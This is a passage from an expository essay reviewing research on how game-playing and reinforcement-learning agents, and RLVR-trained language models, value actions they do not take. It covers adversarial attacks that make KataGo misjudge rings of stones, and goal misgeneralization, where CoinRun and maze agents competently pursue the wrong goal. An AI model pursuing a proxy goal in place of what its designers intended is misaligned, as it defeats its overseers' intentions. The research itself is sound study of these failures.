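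Move 78 shows the opposite result. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee played it, and then lost the game. The search also uses priors to choose which of the opponent's replies to examine. If it almost never examines a strong reply, it overvalues the moves that allow that reply. This is a plausible explanation of the loss, though the published probability alone doesn't establish it. Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team said in June 2016 that they had fixed the weakness and that the program would now keep its advantage after move 78.

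So an action to which the policy assigns a very low probability can still have a high value, but the search may not find it in time. In both cases, the policy was also initially trained on human games, unlike AlphaZero's.

### Chess networks that find a move and then drop it

More recent work examines what the network computes before any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. In some positions, the network represented moves it would play later in a winning line, and those representations affected which move it chose first. For example, changing the network's activity for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move.

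Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. This behavior varies a lot with the position. A policy network can therefore contain a lot of information about a move's consequences, even though it outputs only a list of probabilities.

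In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what happens when Leela's policy gets a puzzle wrong. They applied the policy's output stage to the network's activity after each of its fifteen layers to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, and 87% involved a sacrifice. In about two thirds of cases, the final policy preferred a quiet move.

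Leela's value output shares most of its network with the policy. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system trained to win can't represent the value of a sacrifice it doesn't choose. But the 97% figure probably overstates how well Leela judges sacrifices in general, because Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles where the policy would find the rest of the winning line after the first move.

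Luck may explain why a middle layer found the right move in some of the forgotten puzzles, since fifteen layers give fifteen chances to guess it, but it doesn't explain the results when Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests of look-ahead on these puzzles. In one puzzle with a forced mate in two, they cut a single connection that carries information about the player's second move back to the first, and the probability of the correct first move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The effects across the dataset were similar to those in puzzles that Leela solves, although somewhat smaller.

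Leela's later layers increasingly favour safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the policy solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The preference for safety is probably a good rule for ordinary games that the network applies too widely. It isn't simply a defect, since the full network plays far better overall than the policy read from any earlier layer.

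The training objective doesn't require this mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the policy would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. They most likely never did, and the policy appears to rate these untried sacrifices poorly because they resemble bad moves.

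With enough search, Leela still finds the correct moves, because the critic's estimates can outweigh the low priors. The search takes longer than it would with priors read from the second-to-last layer. The causal tests used only one Leela network, but the researchers found forgotten puzzles in several others.

### KataGo's confident mistakes

Search helps much less when the critic is wrong. The clearest examples come from KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In Go, players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group.

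Go programs had known blind spots before anyone searched for them systematically. A *ladder* is a forced chase that can run diagonally across the whole board. The players have few choices along the way, but the outcome may depend on a stone on the far side, and programs can misjudge the result even after thousands of simulations. Programs also sometimes miss that an opponent can capture a very large group on the next move. Another blind spot is openings such as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, where a player needs to find several unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage.

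*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes how KataGo's developers dealt with these problems. They gave the network the results of hand-written calculations for ladders and liberties, and added a large collection of Flying Dagger variations to its training. The added variations are more informative here because the reward for winning stayed the same, and KataGo learned to play the openings better once it had examples of the moves it had been missing.

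Wang and colleagues looked for unnoticed weaknesses in KataGo by training an *adversary*, a program that learns only to beat one fixed opponent. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, they trained another adversary, which learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

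With this *cyclic attack*, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary was not a good Go player in general, and even amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

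For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate collapsed shortly before the capture, often just one move before. More search helped somewhat, but search relies on the critic to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the critic misjudges nearly all positions with a threatened ring, examining more of them won't correct the mistake until the search gets close enough to the capture.

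This resembles the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues found, although KataGo collects its own data. Such rings are very rare in normal games, so self-play gave KataGo little training on them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once as information passes around it, and so greatly overestimates the group's safety.

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using positions that Wu had selected by hand, with the cyclic attack already under way, to start about 0.08% of its self-play games. Within six months, the original adversary won only about 6% of games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when it searched. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it learned a variant of the attack that won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

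Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. The first was further training on the chosen positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design. New adversaries often beat every one of these programs.

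| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Chosen positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
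| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows with the same defence but different amounts of search mostly come from different adversaries, so they don't isolate the effect of search. The 91% result came from a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The adversary with an 81% win rate won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Defences also worked well against fixed attacks, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, though nobody had shown this as of 2024.

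Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, which would seem to support the strong claim, but the games don't quite establish this. Wang and colleagues had compared KataGo's activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. A few units in a late layer responded very differently to the two positions, and training on cyclic positions changed the same units. The network seems to register something about the ring, but its value estimate doesn't use that information correctly.

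KataGo's objective never excluded these positions. A player who loses a ring of stones loses the game, and the reward reflects that loss whenever it happens. The weakness is good evidence for the weak claim about untried moves, because it shows that a system can be badly and confidently wrong about moves its training rarely reached, and that it may learn to recognise one version of a danger without recognising the next.

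### New ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's training did not limit it to chess moves people already valued, even if it narrowed the range of moves it considers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players might not know, then tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

Their method compares lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it examined and rejected. Suppose $z^+_t$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z^-_t$ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. The researchers look for a direction $v$ for which

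$$v \cdot z^+_t \ge v \cdot z^-_t$$

at every step, using as few units as possible. Such a direction may correspond to something the preferred plan increases, such as control of space. When they did this for known strategic themes and pushed the network's activity along the resulting directions, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on those themes. This suggests that the directions affect its choices and don't merely accompany them.

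To find new ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They represented each candidate idea as a direction in the network's internal activity, and kept it only if examples of it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns of activity from human games could account for those directions just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

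Four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles at each stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved just one more puzzle than before. No comparison group studied other material, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The study provides some evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero, but only weak evidence of how much these players learned.

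One example is a strategic queen sacrifice. AlphaZero first moves its bishop to a square where Black will want to chase it away with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one line of the search, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, then keeps developing pieces with no immediate threat of checkmate. White is better at the end of this line, but would be lost if Black's pawn had not advanced.

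This fits the online commenter's prediction that AlphaZero could recognise the value of a strategic queen sacrifice. The program had learned enough about when such a sacrifice works to prepare for it several moves ahead. AlphaZero used its network and search together here, so we can't tell how the network alone would have judged the sacrifice.

### Different rules and unscored differences

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess, including one without castling and others with more mobile pawns. They started from scratch each time and kept the reward for winning. To estimate what the pieces were worth, they fitted a formula that predicted the results of 10,000 games from the difference in the number of each piece. These are some of the values, measured in pawns:

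| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

When pawns can move sideways, they become much more useful, so a queen is worth only about six of them. AlphaZero moved pawns sideways in nearly every game of that variant, and these moves made up 11.4% of all moves. The same reward can therefore lead to very different valuations under different rules.

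The study shows that AlphaZero can learn to use a move once the rules allow it, but not whether it can evaluate the move beforehand. The policy gives an illegal move a probability of zero, and each variant had its own network, so nobody tested how a network trained without castling would evaluate castling. The piece values also come from game results, not from the networks' activity.

The study offers some evidence of how AlphaZero handled differences that its reward didn't score. Quick and slow wins earned the same reward, so it didn't try to win as fast as possible. In a variant where players could capture their own pieces, it occasionally captured its own queen for no good reason in positions it was already winning. In another, where stalemate counted as a win, it often chose stalemate when checkmate was also available. These choices don't show whether the network represented the differences,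 because acting on them wouldn't have increased its reward.

The examples from games mostly concern sacrifices and rare positions. The goal of winning covers both, even if training seldom reaches them, so a program can learn their value from the right games or sometimes infer it from similar positions. These examples provide little evidence about whether a program can judge a move by a standard outside its objective. Schut and colleagues, not AlphaZero, selected the ideas that would be useful for teaching. To learn which chess variants people would enjoy, Tomašev and colleagues asked Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, to study AlphaZero's games and judge their appeal.

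## Whether small trained agents can rank the moves they do not take

A chess program normally plays only the move it rates highest, so researchers can learn little from its games about how it ranks the others. With smaller agents, they can make the agent take its second or last choice instead and measure how much worse it does.

### Forcing an agent off its first choice

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that play the Atari games BankHeist, RoadRunner and Freeway. The agents learned by Q-learning with a neural network, and they normally take the action with the highest value. In the test, Korkmaz picks a random share of the states in a game and makes the agent take its second-ranked action there, or its lowest-ranked one. The agent plays normally everywhere else. The cost is the relative fall in score,

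$$P = \frac{S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{forced}}}{S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{min}}},$$

where $S_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest score the game allows. If an agent normally scores 1,000, the minimum is 0, and the forced actions bring its score down to 700, then $P$ is 0.3. Korkmaz varies the share from none of the states to all of them and takes the area under the resulting curve, which is the average fall. If an agent's values are informative, its second choices should cost less than its last choices.

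Korkmaz compares ordinary agents with agents trained to resist small changes in their input. A change to an image that a person wouldn't notice can make a network pick a different action. To discourage this, the resistant agents' training objective includes a penalty that is higher when a small change could bring another action close to the top-ranked one or above it.

| Game | Ordinary agent, second choice | Ordinary agent, last choice | Resistant agent, second choice | Resistant agent, last choice |
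|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In BankHeist, the ordinary agent lost about twice as much from its last choices as from its second choices, and the gap was clear in RoadRunner too. The gap in Freeway was only 0.009, about the size of the measurement error. Either the agent couldn't rank its inferior actions in that game or they were about equally bad.

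The resistant agents lost more from their second choices than from their last choices in all three games. Korkmaz describes their values for these actions as random, but random values should produce roughly equal losses. A reversal in every game looks more like a systematic distortion. The resistant agents also gave their top actions higher values than the ordinary agents did, although both scored about equally well in normal play.

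The areas only roughly measure how accurate the values are. An action value assumes normal play afterwards, but when Korkmaz forces the action in half of all states, the agent soon has to make another inferior move. The test also doesn't check how the agent orders the actions between the second and the last.

Still, the results for BankHeist and RoadRunner are good evidence against the strong claim. The ordinary agents pass the test of reading a value off, and this takes no probe because the network outputs the values directly. If someone bars the top action, the agents should also pass the test of unprompted choice, as the value table did at the maze junction.

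Korkmaz draws the broader conclusion that standard reinforcement learning inherently learns the values of alternatives and in this respect resembles human decision-making. The experiments support the claim about values only for one kind of Q-learning in a few games, and a policy-gradient agent has no output that gives a value for each action. The experiments also don't compare the agents with people.

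### How resistance training can reorder the other moves

The ordinary and resistant agents had the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference between them. Korkmaz offers a mathematical explanation that starts with the case where two moves are nearly tied.

Suppose moves A and B have true values of 0.005 and 0 in one situation, and 0.8 and 1 in another situation one unit away. If a network's values change linearly between the two situations, B overtakes A only about 0.024 units from the first. A very small change in the input therefore switches the top move, even though the network's values are correct in both situations. If the network instead valued A at 0.8 and B at 0.7 in the first situation, switching the top move would take a larger change. The network would still pick the right move in that situation, but it would overrate the move by a factor of 160.

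With three moves, resistance training can also put the inferior moves in the wrong order. Korkmaz's example has two situations, and every move leads from one to the other. Call the moves *push*, *wait* and *pull*. Suppose that later rewards count for 0.9 of their size and that the immediate rewards give these true values:

| Move | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0.45 |
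| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull | 0.45 | 1 |

The network computes each move's value as $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is the weight vector for that move and $h$ is a point representing the situation. Multiplying the weights for push and pull by 1.1 and the weights for wait by 0.9 changes the values in the first situation to 1.1 for push, 0.45 for wait and 0.495 for pull. Push is still the best move, but pull now ranks above wait.

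The penalty makes this change worthwhile. For each situation $s$ with best move $a^*$, it takes the worst case over all nearby inputs $\hat s$:

$$\max_{\hat s}\,\max_{a \neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\big].$$

If inputs can shift by up to 0.1, this is $0.5 - 1 + 0.1\sqrt2$, or about −0.359, for the true values. After the change, it is $0.495 - 1.1 + 0.11\sqrt2$, or about −0.449. The sum over both situations falls by about 0.18, while the ordinary Q-learning error rises only from zero to about 0.007, so the wrong values give a better total than the true ones.

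Wait has the second-highest value in both situations, so lowering its value widens the gap between it and the best move. Raising the value of push widens this gap in the first situation, and raising the value of pull widens it in the second. But the network uses the same weights for pull in both situations, so the value of pull also rises in the first situation, where pull was the worst move, and becomes higher than the value of wait.

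Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* gives the conditions for the theorem. If $\delta$ is the true value of the second-best move, $\eta$ is that of the worst, and $\lambda$ is the fraction by which the weights change, the conditions include

$$(1-\lambda)\,\delta < (1+\lambda)\,\eta < \delta$$

and $\lambda < 1/4$. Here, $0.45 < 0.495 < 0.5$ and $\lambda$ is 0.1, so both hold.

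The theorem shows that such a case exists. It doesn't show that training would end at these values or that the same thing happens in a deep network, although the Atari results make that plausible. Korkmaz reports similar results for three methods of resistance training.

The network gives the three moves different values in each situation, so it evaluates each one but gets their order wrong. The outcome resembles a state abstraction that preserves only the best move, except that the network hasn't merged anything.

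### Habits that make information unnecessary

An agent can also lose information it needs for ranking moves by settling into a routine. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. In their example, the Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The matching goal gives a reward of 1, the other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent's network also receives its past observations, so it can use the signal later.

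An agent that wanders the maze needs to remember the signal. But a well-trained agent takes an upper path when the signal is green and a lower path when it is purple. From then on, its location shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal without losing any reward.

Suau and colleagues describe the problem in terms of cause and correlation. While the agent follows its routine, it goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so arriving there always earns 1. If someone instead places the agent there, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. The agent's own behaviour created the correlation between location and reward, so the correlation disappears when something else moves the agent.

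To test this, Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and evaluated them in a version of the maze with ice in the middle. The ice made agents on the upper path slide to the lower one, and vice versa. An agent that remembered the signal could still have reached the right goal, but the trained agents could no longer choose it reliably.

The agents' performance in the icy maze improved early in training, then got worse as they settled into their usual paths. This shows that they lost an ability, whereas a single test at the end of training couldn't have ruled out that they never had it.

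Suau and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. Its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key, but during training it always has the key when it gets near the door. When the researchers started it near the door without the key, it did badly. In Diversion, the current observation shows the agent's exact position, including which of two rows it is in. Its usual route never enters the bottom row, so it can learn to ignore which row it is in and then fail when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom one.

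Broader experience prevented much of the damage:

| Training | Performance off the usual path |
|---|---|
| PPO | Fell in all three environments |
| DQN, with a large store of past experience | Stayed optimal in all three |
| DQN in the T-Maze, with a store one tenth the size | Fell |
| DQN in the T-Maze, with the small store and 10% random exploration | Could stay good |
| PPO in the T-Maze, with 20% of actions replaced at random | Stayed good |

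DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. It stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. A store of 100,000 steps still contained the agent's early wandering, but a store of 10,000 soon contained little except the usual paths. Random actions didn't always help PPO. Suau and colleagues found that in Key2Door, random actions could fail to break the correlation.

The PPO agents fail the test of unprompted choice because they choose badly when the best move depends on remembering the signal. Suau and colleagues also examined PPO's learned representations and found that the policy ignored variables it needed, so the agents would probably also fail the test of reading off a value.

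This is one of the better cases for the argument behind the strong claim, because the policy lost a distinction after that distinction stopped affecting reward. However, the loss was due to the narrow range of recent experience, and a policy trained on the same reward with more varied experience kept the distinction. Suau and colleagues also designed these tiny environments to show the effect, so we don't know how common it is in realistic ones.

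### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In the T-Maze, the agent's own routine creates the misleading correlation, but the designers of an environment can also build one in by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate experimentally that agents can keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there.

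Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10. Nothing else earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. This agent resembles the one in the earlier maze example that scored exits by their red signs, because going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training.

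Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained agent missed it somewhat less often. So the coin seems to have had a small influence on the agent's choices, but far too little to make it a reliable goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agents' policy and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the training levels. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a location, the end of the level. A researcher who tests an agent by reading values off its critic could therefore read them accurately and still be wrong about what guides the policy.

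Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. Small changes helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

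In another maze, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing and the delay reduced the value of the reward. The agent therefore ranked a move that earned no reward above one that its training objective rewarded.

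If the test of unprompted choice is whether agents choose by the reward, these agents fail it. They still show clear preferences, which come from training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, consistently favouring colour over shape, although the reward had never determined which of the two mattered.

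### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of choice on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents to reach one object in a small maze, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. Brown and Young then trained most of the agents on another object in a second stage. Different combinations of objects produced 108 agents, each with its own training history.

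Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes for each pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. These 108 agents had trained in mazes with only one object at a time, so the objective included no preference between two objects.

The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score $V$ and assumed that an agent picks object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

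$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

This model must account for all 276 pairs with only 24 scores, so it would fit poorly if the agent's preferences were often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.7% of these held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

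Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and crosses influenced them most. Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second, even for features that were not rewarded there. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, while its preference for the second object's new feature grew much less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, reproduces these effects with a small simulation. In its simplest form, it gives each colour and shape a number, and an object's value is the sum of its two features' numbers. Training on an object raises both numbers until their sum reaches a target value. Suppose the target is 2, all the numbers start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn.

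| Stage | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At the start of the second stage, the red diamond is already worth 1 because it is red, so it needs only one more point, which red and diamond share equally. Diamond therefore gains only half of what it would have without the first stage. Cross keeps its value of 1, although the second stage never rewarded it. The red cross is worth 2.5 and the red diamond 2, so this simple version predicts that the agent will choose the red cross about 62% of the time, even though its most recent training was on the red diamond. Reversing the two stages would swap the values of cross and diamond.

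The full method also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, 190 of which had trained on additional sequences with a distracting second object. When they excluded near-ties, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% if they also disregarded the chance that the agent would reach neither object.

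Those percentages come from the data used for fitting, but the method also worked on training sequences it hadn't seen. Its prediction error was 0.153 on those sequences and 0.151 on the full dataset, compared with 0.368 for a method that treated every outcome as equally likely. A version that considered only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage mattered. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full method.

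The agents pass the test of unprompted choice, in that they rank options their objective does not rank. This is evidence against the idea that an agent must be indifferent between options its reward does not distinguish. It also shows that a preference can persist through later training that does not directly reinforce it.

The scores measure the agents' choices and don't show that anything inside the networks represents a value. A network that only steered towards cross-shaped patches of the image could produce the same consistent ranking. Brown and Young used only one type of network and one training algorithm, trained each agent once, and didn't test Q-learning agents.

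Evidence from inside a network could help settle what produces the ranking. Brown and Young cite a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues that used mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal workings, to find circuits behind the motivation of a maze-solving agent. Finding such a circuit is a step towards the test of changing the pattern, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent has values for the objects it passes up.

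### When a policy stops distinguishing situations

Policy confounding removes particular distinctions between situations but leaves an agent competent on its usual path. Training with PPO can also damage a network so badly that it hardly distinguishes any situations. Moalla, Miele and colleagues studied this in six Atari games and four simulated robots in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024).

They measured the *rank* of the activity in the last layer before the network's output, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of its variation. If the layer has several hundred units but their activity varies almost entirely along five directions, the rank is 5. The policy network's rank eventually declined in five of the six games. It also declined in seven of eight robot tests, which covered two versions of the network for each robot. Performance collapsed in three of the games and for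 three of the robots.

At the extreme, every unit in the layer is inactive for every input. The output then depends only on constants, so each action's probability is the same in every situation. The policy no longer responds to the game, though its near-random actions may look like exploration.

PPO is supposed to prevent sudden changes like this. In each situation, it stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once that change exceeds a set limit. The limit works less well when the network represents different situations in nearly the same way. Suppose the network's activity varies along only one direction, with a value of 1 in one situation and 2 in another. An update that raises the log-odds of an action by 0.1 in the first situation raises them by 0.2 in the second, even if the change in the second has already reached the limit. Moalla and colleagues found that the policy exceeded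 these limits most severely around the time its representation collapsed. By then, the network had also become worse at learning new outputs, which made recovery very difficult.

A fully collapsed policy would fail all four tests, but this only weakly supports the strong claim, because a collapsed policy can't pick the best move either. Before the collapse, a falling rank shows that the layer's activity varies in fewer ways, but not which information the layer has lost. A lower rank can even help a network generalise, unless it is extremely low.

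The collapse can also be confined to part of the system. Moalla and colleagues mostly used separate networks for the policy and the critic, and in the game Phoenix the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed. The critic could therefore still distinguish situations that the policy treated as identical, but its high rank doesn't show that its value estimates were accurate.

Changes to training can reduce the damage. Moalla and colleagues added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal activity between updates, which kept the rank higher and prevented performance from collapsing in the games Phoenix and NameThisGame. Letting the policy and critic share most of their layers also helped in those two games, where rewards are frequent, but made things worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare and the critic's representation collapsed first. When the researchers hid 90%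 of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing layers became harmful there too, which suggests that the critic needs frequent rewards to keep the shared representation useful.

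## Whether reward training erases a language model's other solutions

Suppose a language model knows two correct methods for solving a maths problem and uses one of them nine times in ten. Both earn the same reward, so the training objective doesn't penalise the rarer method. But the model might still lose it, just as the T-Maze agents that settled into a routine lost information they had once used. The model could then fail on problems that only that method can solve.

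The standard way to train models on such problems is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A program checks each attempt and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. For maths, the checker compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem and computes each attempt's advantage as

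$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### When more attempts favour the untrained model

Researchers compare models before and after RLVR by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

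A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Which of two models looks better can therefore depend on $k$, as in this invented example with two problems:

| Model | Success on A, per attempt | Success on B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

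The trained model is fifteen times as accurate on a single attempt, but it almost never solves B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have had no reward training, with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In maths, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability. They concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains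 a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend what the model could solve.

When $k$ is large, a model may reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model had solved 25 such questions. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its questions, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems, the base model had valid reasoning in five of its six clear cases. The coding results are also hard to explain by luck, because a guess rarely passes every test.

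These checks are reassuring at a few hundred attempts, but less so at several thousand. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. A trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is right by chance less often, which could make it look as if it had lost an ability.

### Solutions too rare to turn up

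A softmax with finite logits never gives a token (a word or part of a word) a probability of exactly zero. A model that samples from the full softmax can therefore still produce any finite answer after training, so its support, the set of answers it can produce, never shrinks in the exact sense. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore study practical support. A question will usually look unsolvable in a test of $n$ attempts if the model's chance of solving it is far below $1/n$ per attempt.

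They gave base and trained models the same questions and sorted the questions into four groups. A question is *preserved* if both models solve it at least once, *shrunk* if only the base model does, *expanded* if only the trained model does, and *out of support* if neither does. In most comparisons, the models had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. In the OLMo comparison, which covered only maths, they had 256.

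| Trained model | Preserved | Shrunk | Expanded | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but both are small compared with the number of questions preserved. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A question that each model solves on average once in $n$ attempts has only a 63% chance of being solved at least once in a given set of $n$ attempts, so even two identical models would differ on some questions. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain OLMo's 104 losses and 83 gains but can't plausibly explain 175 losses and 48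 gains.

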